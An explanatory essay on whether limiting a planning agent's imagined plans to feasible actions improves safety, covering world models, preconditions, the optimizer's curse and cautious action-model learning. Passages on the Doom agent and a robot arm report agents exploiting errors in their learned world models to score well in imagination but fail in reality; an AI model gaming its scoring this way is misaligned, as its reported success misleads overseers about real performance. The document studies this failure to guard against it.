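# Restricting a planning agent's imagination to feasible actions: does it make the agent safer?

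## The claim, and what "feasible" and "safe" mean in it

A model-based agent is an AI system that chooses its actions using a world model, a learned model that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. The agent may be, for example, a robot in a warehouse or kitchen, or software playing a video game. Before it acts, it uses the model to predict where different courses of action would lead, which researchers call planning in imagination. A common mistake of learned models is to predict a good result for an action that the agent could not carry out. Several research groups have built agents that leave impossible actions out of their imagined plans, and some of the researchers have suggested that such agents could be safer as well as more capable. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "feasible" and "safe" mean.

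### How the agent plans

To plan, the agent takes a candidate sequence of actions and feeds the current state and the first action to the world model, which returns a predicted next state. It feeds that state back in with the next action, and so on to the end of the sequence. The resulting series of imagined states is a rollout. The agent then scores the rollout, usually by adding up the predicted rewards and counting later ones for less: G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. It does this for many candidate sequences and picks the one with the best score.

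In model predictive control, a widely used version of the loop, the agent executes only the first action of its planned sequence, observes what happened, and plans again from there. The thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example with three possible actions and a budget of three simulated steps. The program simulates the most promising branch at each turn. When the budget runs out, it takes the first action of the path with the highest estimated return (0.4 in the example), and at the next step it can start a new search. Because a real observation replaces the imagined state after every step, replanning limits how long a wrong prediction can influence the agent's actions, though it cannot undo an action already taken.

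All of this happens at the moment of choice, so researchers call it decision-time planning. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare it with background planning, in which the agent practices on imagined experience to improve a policy, a rule that leads directly from states to actions. An early example is Dyna, which Sutton described in 1990 in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. Dyna learned a model of a small maze while moving through it, and applied the same learning rule to real steps and to "hypothetical" steps taken inside the model. With 100 hypothetical steps for every real one, it generally found the best route by its fourth trip from start to goal. When it acted, it followed its policy, and "no planning intervenes between perception and action"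 (*Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*).

Restricting imagination in a decision-time planner removes impossible plans from the options the agent is about to consider. In background planning, the restriction changes the imagined experience used to train the policy, perhaps long before the agent acts. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the safety literature (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), points out that a policy trained this way can keep the biases of its imagined experience even after it stops using the model.

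### The claim

The safety claim comes from Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AGWM*, short for "affordance-grounded world model". An affordance is an action that a given state makes possible for a given agent, and their model tracks which affordances the agent's earlier actions have made available. In a closing paragraph on broader impact, they write that world models of this kind "could improve the safety and reliability of autonomous agents deployed in structured environments", because such an agent would imagine "feasible action sequences rather than arbitrary counterfactuals".

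Zhang and colleagues offer this as a possibility. In the same paragraph, they note that they evaluated the model only on simulated benchmarks and that physical systems would need further safety validation. Their experiments measure the quality of the model's predictions, not how much harm an agent does. They state the worry more strongly in their introduction, arguing that an agent that cannot tell which actions are available may commit to plans that are "physically or logically impossible", and so chase goals it can never reach or take steps it cannot reverse. There they also describe an agent that plans at decision time by selecting the best imagined sequence, whereas the system they go on to present uses imagined trajectories to train a policy. The claim therefore has two versions, since the restriction could filter either the plans an agent chooses from or the imagined experience it trains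 on, and evidence for one version does not necessarily support the other.

### A kitchen robot, and the idea of a precondition

Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot to warm some soup. The robot might imagine a plan that starts with taking a bowl from a cabinet, which is infeasible because the cabinet is locked. It might also imagine microwaving the soup in a bowl that is already on the counter, without removing the metal spoon standing in it. That plan is feasible but unsafe, because the spoon may cause sparks or a fire.

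What rules out the cabinet plan is a failed precondition. A precondition is a condition that must hold in a state before the agent can carry out a particular action there: to take the bowl, the robot needs an open door and a free hand, and to open the door it needs the lock off. AI planning has used preconditions for more than half a century. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, set out a problem-solving program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute in which every action had a name, a precondition and a list of effects. To push an object from one place to another, for instance, the robot and the object must both be at the starting place. The program could apply an action only where it could prove, from its description of the state, that the precondition held. (Confusingly for a modern reader, Nilsson and Fikes call that description a "world model". They mean a set of logical statements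 about one state, and not a learned predictor.)

Programmers wrote the preconditions for STRIPS by hand, but a current learned model can produce them. The model in *VIDEAS* (2026) takes a written description of the state and an intended action, lists the action's preconditions, and marks each one true or false in that state. For the kitchen robot, it would mark "the cabinet is unlocked" as false.

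A plan needs one such check for each action. Following the notation of Zhang and colleagues, let F(s) be the set of actions whose preconditions hold in state s. A plan a₁, a₂, …, aₙ is feasible if a₁ belongs to F(s₁), a₂ belongs to F(s₂), and so on, where s₂ is the state that a₁ actually produces from s₁. If a key hangs beside the cabinet, "take the key, unlock the door, open it, take the bowl" is a feasible plan, even though the robot could not take the bowl in the current state. A filter that checked every action against the current state would wrongly reject this plan, and a filter that ignored the lock would wrongly accept the shorter plan "open the door, take the bowl".

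The thesis on planning instead adopts a common simplification, that every action is available at all times. In Sutton's maze, a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was, so trying an impossible action wastes only one step. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) gives a robotic example. A robot hand beside a block can run its pick-up routine and end up holding the block, while a hand across the room can run the same routine and close on nothing. Picking up the block is an affordance only in the first case, where the intended result follows. A real arm still moves when the attempt fails, and it could hit something in the room.

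### What "counterfactual" means here

The phrase "arbitrary counterfactuals" is unfortunate because it suggests that a safe agent would stick to the facts, which no planner could do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes counterfactuals as conditionals about hypothetical possibilities, which need not be contrary to fact despite the name. For example, a doctor might say that if Jones had swallowed arsenic, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he shows now, and then conclude that he did swallow it.

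In this sense, every rollout of actions not yet taken is a counterfactual, because it predicts what would happen if the robot took them. This includes the plan the robot goes on to execute as well as the plans it drops. An agent without counterfactuals would have nothing to compare. So Zhang and colleagues need to distinguish imagined plans that the agent could carry out from those it could not.

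The encyclopedia's distinction between what is possible and what someone is able to do fits the kitchen better than the term "counterpossible", which philosophers use for a conditional with an impossible antecedent. In theory it is possible for you to teleport to Jupiter, but you are unable to. On one influential but much disputed analysis, being able to do something means that you would succeed if you tried. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles* explains that philosophers usually reserve "counterpossible" for the strictest kind of impossibility, such as squaring the circle, and use "counterlegal" when only the laws of nature forbid the antecedent. A robot that takes a bowl from a locked cabinet because someone left the key in the lock breaks no law of logic or physics.

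That analysis helps locate the world model's error. "If the robot took the bowl from the cabinet, it would be holding a bowl" is true whether or not the cabinet is locked, but "If the robot tried to take the bowl from the cabinet, it would be holding a bowl" is false when it is locked. A model trained mostly on successful attempts can correctly predict the result of taking the bowl, but the planner needs a prediction of what happens when the robot tries to take it. Zhang and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between whether an action is allowed now and what it will do.

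### Three meanings of "feasible"

The claim relies on the definition given above, on which a plan is feasible when each action's preconditions hold in turn. The weak point of this definition is that the preconditions may be impossible to list in full. The encyclopedia's entry gives the example "If I had struck this match, it would have lit." This seems true, but only given oxygen, a dry match, not too much wind and enough friction, and the list has no obvious end. Any list that a programmer writes or a model learns includes only some of these conditions, so a plan can satisfy every listed precondition and still fail because of one that nobody thought of.

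Other researchers apply "feasible" to the state the agent aims to reach rather than to the actions that lead there. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) call a target feasible within τ steps if the agent, starting from its current state and following its policy, has a nonzero probability of reaching it. They distinguish targets that can never occur from targets that the agent cannot reach from its current state. In their test game, the agent can pick up a sword and a shield but never drop them. A game state with no agent in it is an example of the first kind, and a state without the sword becomes an example of the second once the agent has picked the sword up. Similarly, a kitchen robot that has boiled an egg cannot make it raw again. Under this definition, even a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a target makes it feasible, and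 feasibility depends on the agent's policy as well as on the world.

In a third usage, an imagined plan is acceptable if it stays within the model's coverage, the part of the space of states and actions that its training data represent. Coverage is often narrow. The thesis on planning notes that when researchers train a model on random behavior before the agent learns anything, the data stay close to the starting states, because random behavior seldom gets far. Outside coverage, a model's output depends more on its designer's assumptions than on experience. Sutton made such an assumption explicit in some of his experiments, where Dyna could imagine actions it had never tried. He had the model predict that each of these actions would earn no reward and leave the state unchanged.

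One of these properties can easily hold without the others. The robot may have a thousand recordings of bowls being taken out of that cabinet, all from days when it was unlocked, so the data cover the action well even though its precondition now fails. It may meet a new kind of cabinet that it could open without trouble, though nothing like it appears in the data. And "a bowl in the hand" is a reachable state because there is a bowl on the counter, even though the plan that goes through the locked door cannot work. A filter based on one of these properties will therefore make different mistakes from one based on another.

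### Three meanings of "safe"

In the least demanding sense, a plan is "safe" if it runs as predicted. This is really reliability, which Zhang and colleagues mention together with safety. Feasibility bears directly on it, because a plan with an impossible step cannot run as predicted. But a plan can run as predicted and still be dangerous. A model with good data on metal in microwave ovens would correctly predict that the spoon plan causes sparks, so the plan would count as safe in this sense.

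More often, "safe" means that no hazard harms people, property or the agent itself. The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the word "affordance", and his 1979 book chapter *The Theory of Affordances* defines affordances as what an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". A knife affords cutting and also being cut, and the brink of a cliff affords walking along and also falling off. An agent that imagined only what its surroundings afford would still imagine the fall. To avoid it, the agent also needs a model that predicts the fall and a score that counts it. Wang and colleagues accordingly write safety cost separately from reward, and they caution that a planner that finds no violations in its model may still be unsafe if the model omits the relevant event. For example, a robot whose model doesn't include sparks will rate the spoon plan as highly as any other way of heating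 soup.

In the most demanding sense of "safe", the result must be what people wanted. The robot could take the spoon out, heat the bowl without incident, and serve steaming gazpacho to someone who had only asked it to take the chill off. Every precondition would hold, every prediction would come true and nobody would be hurt, but the robot's score would represent the wrong goal. Wang and colleagues list such errors separately from errors in the predicted dynamics, because a more accurate predictor doesn't correct them.

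## Why planners choose impossible plans, and when that causes harm

A planner whose world model is badly wrong about one plan in a hundred can go wrong far more often than one time in a hundred. The planner picks the plan with the highest score, and a plan can score highly because the model is wrong about it. The planner therefore tends to pick plans that the model overrates, which researchers call model exploitation. This can make impossible plans a serious problem even when the model usually gives them low scores.

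Impossible plans are less clearly a safety problem, since a robot that tugs at a locked cabinet may only waste a few seconds. Removing them makes an agent safer only if the agent would otherwise have chosen them and trying them does more harm than whatever the agent does instead.

### Picking the best of many uncertain scores

The effect is statistical, and it also occurs when people choose between investments. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies decisions in which an analyst estimates the value of each option and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest one tends to be too high, because an overrated option is more likely to be chosen. Suppose that several options are all worth 0, and that the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. According to textbook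 figures quoted in the post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the highest estimate will be about 0.85 on average with three options and about 2 with thirty.

The overestimate shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. In Smith and Winkler's simulation, after a 2007 correction fixed an error in it, the winning estimate is 0.54 too high when the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 too high when they are three standard deviations apart. The analyst also chooses fairly well, picking the best option 73% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second.

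In those examples, every estimate is equally uncertain. World models are usually much more accurate about some plans than others, and a planner can then choose very badly. Suppose a planner compares ten feasible plans, each truly worth 5, and the errors in the model's scores are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. The largest of the ten errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the highest score averages 5 + 1.54 × 0.5, or about 5.8.

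The planner now also considers a hundred impossible plans. Each is worth 0 because the robot cannot carry it out, but the model has little data on similar plans, so its errors have a standard deviation of 3. The largest of a hundred errors is on average 2.51 standard deviations, so the highest-scoring impossible plan scores about 7.5. The planner will usually choose it, even though the model's scores for impossible plans correctly average 0.

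Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, a paper on planning for self-driving cars, prove a general version of this. Write J(a) for the model's score for plan a, J\*(a) for its true value, and e(a) = J(a) − J\*(a) for the model's error. Let â be the plan that the planner chooses and a\* the plan that is really best. Since â has the highest score, J(â) ≥ J(a\*). Replacing each J with J\* + e and rearranging gives

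J\*(a\*) − J\*(â) ≤ e(â) − e(a\*).

The left side is the value the planner loses by choosing â. It can be large only if the model overestimates the chosen plan, underestimates the best one, or both. If the model's estimate for each plan is right on average, then e(a\*) averages zero, and the average overestimate of the chosen plan must be at least as large as the average loss. In the example, choosing the best-looking impossible plan loses 5, and the overestimate is 7.5. The proof holds whether or not the plan is feasible. As Qu and colleagues note, the plans the model overestimates are typically ones its training data don't cover, which may include feasible but unfamiliar maneuvers.

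The result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. If all hundred impossible plans go through the same locked door, the model may make the same mistake about all of them. In the extreme case where they share a single error, an impossible plan beats the best feasible one only about 3% of the time, the same as if there were only one impossible plan. With independent errors, this happens more than nine times in ten. Real planners probably fall somewhere in between. However, the example understates the problem by assuming that the model has no bias, whereas a model trained mostly on successful attempts will tend to predict success.

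### How good a filter has to be

Suppose the agent gets a feasibility filter, which removes plans it classifies as impossible before the planner compares them. The filter keeps every feasible plan but wrongly passes 5% of the impossible ones, or about five of the hundred. The best of those five looks worth about 3.5, well below 5.8, so the planner usually chooses a feasible plan. It still chooses an impossible one about one time in eight.

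If the planner searches more widely and considers 10,000 impossible plans, the same filter lets about 500 through. The best of those looks worth about 9, so the planner again chooses an impossible plan almost every time.

| Plans compared | True value | Standard deviation of errors | Best one looks worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 feasible | 5 | 0.5 | 5.8 |
| 100 impossible, no filter | 0 | 3 | 7.5 |
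| 5 impossible, left from 100 by the filter | 0 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 500 impossible, left from 10,000 by the filter | 0 | 3 | 9.1 |

A wider search would also find more feasible plans, but this doesn't help much, because the best of a thousand feasible plans would look worth only 6.6. To keep the number of impossible plans that get through at five, the filter could pass only one in 2,000, instead of one in twenty. A filter that works well in testing may therefore stop working when a faster computer lets the planner search more plans.

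Ten thousand is a realistic number of plans. The strongest standard planner in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) goes through 9,000 imagined rollouts for every decision. It uses the cross-entropy method, which samples plans at random, keeps the best ones, and samples new plans around those.

A 5% error rate may be optimistic for a filter that has to learn what is possible. In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to recognize when a world model predicted a next state that the agent could not reach from its current one. The detector scored a wrong prediction as more suspicious than a correct one 80% of the time in one simulated navigation task and 69% in another, where guessing would give 50%. If the scores for wrong and correct predictions followed normal curves of equal width, then even in the first task, a threshold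 strict enough to catch 95% of the wrong predictions would also reject about two thirds of the correct ones. Other researchers' methods, which filter out impossible targets or penalize plans whose outcomes the model predicts with high uncertainty, face the same trade-off.

*When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026) provides some direct evidence that more planning can make things worse. Chen used a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place. At one decision in each of sixteen test runs, Chen gave the planner 4, 8 or 12 rounds to improve its plan, and left everything else the same. The planner succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 runs respectively. In both runs that went from success to failure, the extra rounds had found a plan with a better predicted score. Model exploitation would produce this pattern, but the study is small. Both of those runs used the same scene, out of eight, and Chen lists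 several other possible causes, such as a poor measure of distance to the goal.

Planners also fail because they don't search well enough. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) kept a world model, its scoring and the number of rollouts fixed, and changed only how the planner sampled its actions. The new planner reached goals that the original one missed. In *Search or Scoring?* (2026), one planner failed 25 times with one world model and 18 times with another. Based on a diagnostic test, 19 of the first 25 failures and 14 of the other 18 were due to the search. A feasibility filter might help such a planner by leaving it less to search through, but the planner's main problem is its search, not a model that makes impossible plans look good.

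### An agent that learned to stop imaginary fireballs

Ha and Schmidhuber describe the best-known case of model exploitation in *World Models* (2018). They used a version of the video game Doom in which the player tries to survive by dodging fireballs that monsters shoot from the far side of a room. They recorded 10,000 games played with random actions, trained a world model on the recordings, and then trained an agent entirely inside the model. In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that kept the imagined monsters from shooting. It could also sometimes move in a way that made a fireball vanish as it formed, which no movement can do in the real game.

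Ha and Schmidhuber used a setting called temperature to adjust how random the model's predictions were. They trained agents at several temperatures, then tested them in the real game. The scores are the average number of time steps survived, out of a maximum of 2,100.

| Temperature | Score in the imagined game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
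| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Agent moving at random | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the imagined monsters did not shoot, no matter what the agent did. The agent got a nearly perfect score in the imagined game without learning to dodge, and in the real game it did no better than an agent moving at random. As *AI Finds A Way* (2026) puts it, an agent trained in a world model "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network".

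The remedy made the model harder to exploit without making its imagined futures more feasible. At a temperature of 1.15, imagined fireballs moved less predictably than those in the real game, and the agent sometimes died for no visible reason. After training in this less realistic model, the agent's score in the real game rose well above the 750 steps that count as solving it. At 1.30, the imagined game was so hard that the agent learned less from it.

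Checking preconditions would not have helped here either, because the agent could only move left, move right or stay put, and all three actions were always allowed. Only the predicted result was impossible, so a filter would have had to examine the imagined states. This was also background planning, so the case shows that training on impossible futures can ruin a policy, but not how often a planner would choose such a future when deciding how to act.

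### A robot arm that missed the cube

The 2026 study by Sommer and Schilling is closer to the kitchen robot. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot arm has to pick up a cube and move it to a target position, using only camera images. Their planner, RP1, is a neural network that starts from an empty plan, uses a world model to predict where the plan leads, and revises it eight times. They trained RP1 by having it improve plans inside the world model, so it both practices in imagination and plans when it has to choose an action.

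Sommer and Schilling examined the episodes in which RP1 failed and found that LeWM, one of their two world models, predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed. They point out that a better search cannot fix this. If the model predicts equally good results for a near miss and a real grasp, the planner has no basis for choosing the real one.

They therefore corrected the model by letting the planner act in the simulator and collecting 3,600 episodes, including the failures. They mixed these in equal parts with the original expert data, trained the world model further on the mixture, and then retrained the planner. They repeated the process once and kept whichever round did better in validation. Success rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWM and from 85.3% to 93.3% with the other world model, PLDM.

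These figures need some adjustment, because a robot that did nothing would have succeeded 56% of the time. As a share of the remaining 44 points, the success rates rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with LeWM and from 66.6% to 84.8% with PLDM. Retraining therefore removed about a third of LeWM's failures and more than half of PLDM's. Sommer and Schilling report that imagined grasps of this kind became much rarer in LeWM, but they give no count and say it remains unclear when the exploitation will return. The extra data may also have improved the models in other ways, so some of the gain may not come from correcting impossible grasps.

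RP1 exploited its model while using only nine rollouts per decision, a thousandth as many as the cross-entropy method. This is consistent with the calculation above, because RP1 had already searched many imagined plans during training. The number of plans an agent considers when it chooses can therefore be a poor measure of the pressure on a filter.

The planner already had a simple coverage restriction. Sommer and Schilling limited every movement to within 2.5 standard deviations of the movements in the expert data, to keep plans close to what the model had been trained on. This restriction still allowed the missed grasps, presumably because a grasp that misses by a centimeter uses much the same movements as one that succeeds. A filter that checked only whether "cube in the gripper" was a reachable state might have allowed them too, because a better-aimed grasp would have reached it. To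 catch the error, a filter would have to check the grasp's precondition, that the cube is between the fingers, and it would need sufficiently accurate information about the scene.

Retraining on the agent's own experience has worked elsewhere. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) describes an agent trained in a world model of a battle game with ten heroes. The model made errors in the situations the agent reached, and new data from real games corrected them. The agent still relied on what the model could represent, winning by controlling lanes and towers and making little use of the stuns and well-timed heals that the model captured poorly.

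### Three kinds of hallucination

An exploit like the missed grasp depends on a hallucination, a prediction that looks plausible but differs from what the real environment would do. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) studied where hallucinations come from. They assembled 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including walking, handling objects and arcade games, and trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 of the tasks. They found three kinds of hallucination.

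In perceptual hallucination, the model misrepresents the present before it predicts anything. For example, when shown an unfamiliar maze, the model could put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. In what Hansen and Wang call action-marginalized hallucination, the model predicts a plausible future but largely ignores the agent's action. In scene-diverging hallucination, a long rollout eventually includes something physically impossible, such as a ball in the game Pong jumping back into play after a point.

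These errors would cause different problems for a feasibility filter. If the kitchen robot's model represents the locked cabinet as unlocked, a filter that reads the same representation will find that every precondition holds. If the model's predictions ignore the robot's actions, it may predict a bowl in the robot's hand at the end of every plan. A filter can remove the plans that go through the locked door, but the remaining predictions will be no more useful. A filter has the best chance with the third kind of error, because a check on each step could reject a bowl that appears on the table from nowhere.

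Hansen and Wang argue that all three come mainly from gaps in the training data's coverage. On four tasks, they found that the model's unreliable predictions were concentrated where training data were sparse, especially around the edges. They also built three warning signals that need no labeled errors, such as how much the model's predictions vary when repeated with different random noise. Across 9,000 test sequences, each signal had an absolute correlation of about 0.8 with how badly the rollout went wrong.

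Correlations like these could have another cause, such as some scenes being harder to predict, but Hansen and Wang also changed the coverage. Originally, the twenty tasks with the most video supplied 26% of the training frames and the twenty with the least supplied 0.7%. When the researchers trained the model further while sampling every task equally often, all three warning signals fell and the rollouts became more accurate. This supports their explanation, at least within the limits they set, which are simulated tasks and a model of this size.

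A more accurate model doesn't always lead to better plans. In a test on ten tasks held out of training, a planner using the model scored 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for random actions. Further training on fifty recordings per task raised the score to 0.33 when the recordings showed an agent seeking out situations where the model seemed to hallucinate, and to 0.36 when they showed expert or human play. With fifty recordings of random behavior, the score fell to 0.23, even though the model's predictions had become much more accurate overall. Each score rests on three attempts per task, so the exact order is uncertain. Still, the result fits the inequality that Qu and colleagues proved, in which the planner's loss depends only on the model's errors for the chosen plan and the best plan, so better predictions for other plans don't help.

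### What happens when the agent tries

An agent that chooses an impossible plan still does something, and the consequences vary a great deal.

An impossible plan often does little harm. If a robot pulls at a cabinet door that won't open, it loses a few seconds. But if it then plans again with the same model from the same state, it may well choose the same plan and make no progress, even if it does no harm.

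A plan can also fail partway through. Suppose a robot plans to lift a pot of hot soup off the stove, carry it to the cabinet and take out a bowl. If the cabinet is locked, the first two steps work and the robot is left holding a hot pot. Replanning after each action helps only if there is a safe way to continue from there. Some planners also replan less often. RP1, for instance, carries out 25 small movements before it replans, so an arm that misses the cube early on may still make the movements for delivering it. Alrasheed and colleagues make a similar point about hallucinated states in general. The error can't be detected from the prediction before the real future arrives, and by then the planner may have acted on it.

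An impossible plan does more harm if one of the steps that did work cannot be undone. The robot might open the last can of soup before it finds out that it cannot get a bowl. Zhang and colleagues worried about agents taking such irreversible steps toward goals they can never reach. The usual way of scoring plans can add to the problem. Many planners score an imagined state by its distance from the goal in the model's internal representation, and that distance is the same in both directions. Sommer and Schilling instead define d(s, g) as the smallest number of actions that takes the agent from state s to state g, or infinity if no sequence of actions does. For a robot that can open cans but not reseal them, d(sealed, open) might be 1, while d(open, sealed) is infinite. A score that is the same in both directions cannot represent such one-way steps correctly, however good the model's predictions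 are.

Finally, the attempt may have a physical effect that the model did not predict. A robot pulling on a locked cabinet could bring it off the wall. The Doom agent tried to extinguish fireballs, and the movements it made in the actual game got it killed. A self-driving car could pull out into a gap in traffic that its model wrongly predicted would open. In cases like these, the attempt itself causes the harm, so a filter that removed the plan would prevent it.

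### Counting the harm

Suppose that 40% of the plans a robot chooses are impossible, and that 5% of the feasible ones cause harm, such as the plan to microwave a bowl with a metal spoon in it. If a perfect feasibility filter makes the robot replace each impossible plan with a feasible one, 5% of all its plans will cause harm.

Whether the filter makes the robot safer depends on how often the failed attempts did harm. If they did harm 2% of the time, the robot's overall rate of harm before the filter was 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 2% = 3.8%, and the filter raised it to 5%. If they did harm 30% of the time, the earlier rate was 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%, and the filter cut it by two thirds.

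More generally, let q be the share of chosen plans that are impossible, f the rate of harm from feasible plans and a the rate of harm from failed attempts. Replacing the impossible plans with feasible ones changes the overall rate of harm by q(f − a). Whatever the share q, the filter reduces harm if failed attempts are more dangerous than feasible plans, and increases it if they are less dangerous. It could easily increase harm for a kitchen robot whose failed attempts are mostly tugs at doors, and reduce it for a car that pulls out into imaginary gaps. None of the experiments above shows which is true of a real robot, because they measured success, survival or prediction accuracy, not how often failed attempts did damage.

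The calculation counts harm per attempt, which makes failed attempts look better than they are if the robot has a fixed amount of work to do. Suppose it keeps trying until it finishes each job, each try has the same 40% chance of being impossible, and every feasible plan finishes the job. It needs about 1.67 attempts per job. If failed attempts do harm 2% of the time, it causes 6.3 harmful events per hundred jobs, compared with 5 with the filter. Counted per job, a perfect filter can never increase harm, because the robot has to carry out one feasible plan either way and each failed attempt only adds to the risk. But if the robot uses the time it saves to do more jobs, the total harm can still go up.

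Both ways of counting assume that the replacement plans are about as dangerous as the other feasible ones, which may not be true. If the robot stopped and asked for help whenever its chosen plan was impossible, and if stopping were harmless, the overall rate of harm per attempt would be 3%, lower than in either of the original cases. But the robot might instead turn to something riskier. For example, once a filter has ruled out the bowl in the locked cabinet, the robot may next choose the bowl on the counter with the spoon in it. If the replacement plans did harm 10% of the time, the overall rate would be 7%.

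## What can be proved when preconditions are learned cautiously

The last calculation assumed a perfect feasibility filter, but the detectors that researchers have trained make many mistakes. Under strict assumptions about the world and the data, however, an agent can learn a filter that never allows an impossible action. The filter allows an action only if everything that was true every time the action worked before is also true now. The proof is short and concerns only whether plans run as predicted.

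### Learning only from plans that worked

In *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, Stern and Juba (2017) considered agents for which even one failed action is unacceptable. Their example is a team of tiny robots that deliver drugs inside a human body and probably can't make a new plan if the first one fails. Because such an agent can't learn by trial and error, it learns from trajectories, which are complete records of plans that a person or another agent has already carried out successfully.

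Each trajectory lists the states and actions in order. A state is a set of facts, such as "the cabinet is unlocked" and "the bowl is on the counter". The agent knows which facts to track, but not which ones are preconditions or effects of each action. An action model describes each action's preconditions and effects.

Stern and Juba call an action model safe if every action it allows in a state is possible there and leads to exactly the state the model predicts. This is the least demanding sense of "safe", since it requires only that plans run as predicted.

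Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, express the learning method as three rules:

- A fact that was false just before an action ran is not a precondition of that action.
- A fact that was false just after the action ran is not an effect of it.
- A fact that was false before the action and true after it must be an effect.

The learner starts with the most cautious model possible. It assumes that no action has any effects and that every action requires every fact and its opposite, so no action is possible. It then goes through the trajectories, removing preconditions and adding effects. The preconditions left for each action are the facts that were true every time it ran.

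The resulting model is safe partly because its preconditions allow an action only when the action is possible. Every recorded run of an action succeeded, so the action's real preconditions were true each time, and the learner kept them all. It may have kept other facts as well, but whenever all the facts it kept are true, the real preconditions are true too.

Every effect that the learner lists is real, because the fact changed when the action ran and nothing else was happening. But the learner may miss some effects. Suppose that closing the cabinet also turns off a lamp inside it, and that the lamp was already off in every recording. The learner doesn't list this effect, because the lamp never changed. However, it keeps "the lamp is off" as a precondition, because that was true before every run. The model therefore lets the robot close the cabinet only when the lamp is already off, so the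 missing effect makes no difference. The same is true of any missed effect, because the learner would have listed it if the fact had ever been false before a run.

A whole plan therefore works. The first action starts from the real current state, so it is possible and leads to the predicted state. The second action starts from that state, so it also works as predicted, and so on until the robot reaches the predicted final state, in which the goal holds.

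This argument holds for any number of trajectories. With none, the agent's model allows no actions, so the agent is safe but useless.

### A truck and a package

Stern and Juba illustrate the method with a truck, a package and three places (A, B and C). In the first trajectory, the truck starts at A and the package at B. The truck drives to B, picks up the package, drives to C and unloads it. Applying the rules to this one trajectory gives the preconditions in the middle column.

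| Action | Preconditions learned from one trajectory | Real preconditions |
|---|---|---|
| Drive from A to B | Truck at A, package at B | Truck at A |
| Pick up at B | Truck at B, package at B | The same |
| Drive from B to C | Truck at B, package on truck | Truck at B |
| Unload at C | Truck at C, package on truck | The same |

The preconditions for driving are too strict, because a truck can drive regardless of where the package is. If the truck and the package are both at A, the learned model doesn't allow the truck to drive to B. In Stern and Juba's example, a second trajectory removes both surplus conditions. A trip from A through B to C with the package left at A would be enough, because the truck would then have driven each stretch with the package in different places. The learner still couldn't deliver a package from A, because it has never seen the truck pick one up there.

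Juba and colleagues reduce the number of examples needed by treating all the drives as one general action, "drive the truck from one place to another". In a similar example with ten specific actions, the original method needs at least ten recorded steps, one for each. The general method learns how driving works from two drives. It assumes that an action's preconditions involve only the objects the action names, which here are the truck and the two places, so it rules out the package's location as a precondition. If a truck couldn't drive with a package hanging off the back, the method would miss that.

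### The price of caution

More examples make the learned model more useful, though no safer. Stern and Juba assume that the training problems and the new problems come from the same source. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model fails to solve at most a share ε of the new solvable problems if the number of trajectories m satisfies

m ≥ (2 ln d) · |A| / ε · (|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ)),

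where |A| is the number of actions, |X| is the number of variables that describe a state, and d is the largest number of values that a variable can have. For the truck example, with twelve actions and both ε and δ set to 5%, this comes to about 7,300 trajectories.

For their version of the truck problem, Juba and colleagues need only 324 recorded trajectories. Their general actions leave six places in the model where a fact could matter. In each, the fact could be a precondition, its opposite could be one, or neither, and the same three options exist for effects. This makes 3¹², or 531,441, possible models. The probability that a model which rules out more than 5% of successful trajectories is consistent with all 324 recorded ones is at most 0.95³²⁴, or about 6 in 100 million. Multiplying this by the number of possible models shows that the probability of any such model remaining is at most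 about 3%.

In practice, the learner often needs far fewer examples. Juba and colleagues tested it in twelve planning-competition domains, and it recovered the real action model in each from one or two trajectories. These tests were favorable because the records were complete and error-free, and every domain fitted the method's assumptions.

Before it has seen enough, the agent will refuse some problems that it could have solved, and its refusals can be misleading. If a share μ of all problems is solvable and the agent fails on a share ε of those, the share of its refusals that are mistaken is

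εμ / (1 − (1 − ε)μ).

With μ = 90% and ε = 5%, this is 31%. So even if an agent solves 95% of the solvable problems, almost a third of the problems for which it finds no plan are solvable.

Juba and colleagues prove that no other method could do better with the same trajectories and assumptions. If a fact was true every time an action ran, the data can't rule it out as a precondition, so any method that guarantees safety must require it. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) contrasts this pessimistic approach with an optimistic one that can also learn from failed attempts. But the optimistic model allows whatever the data haven't ruled out, so its plans may fail.

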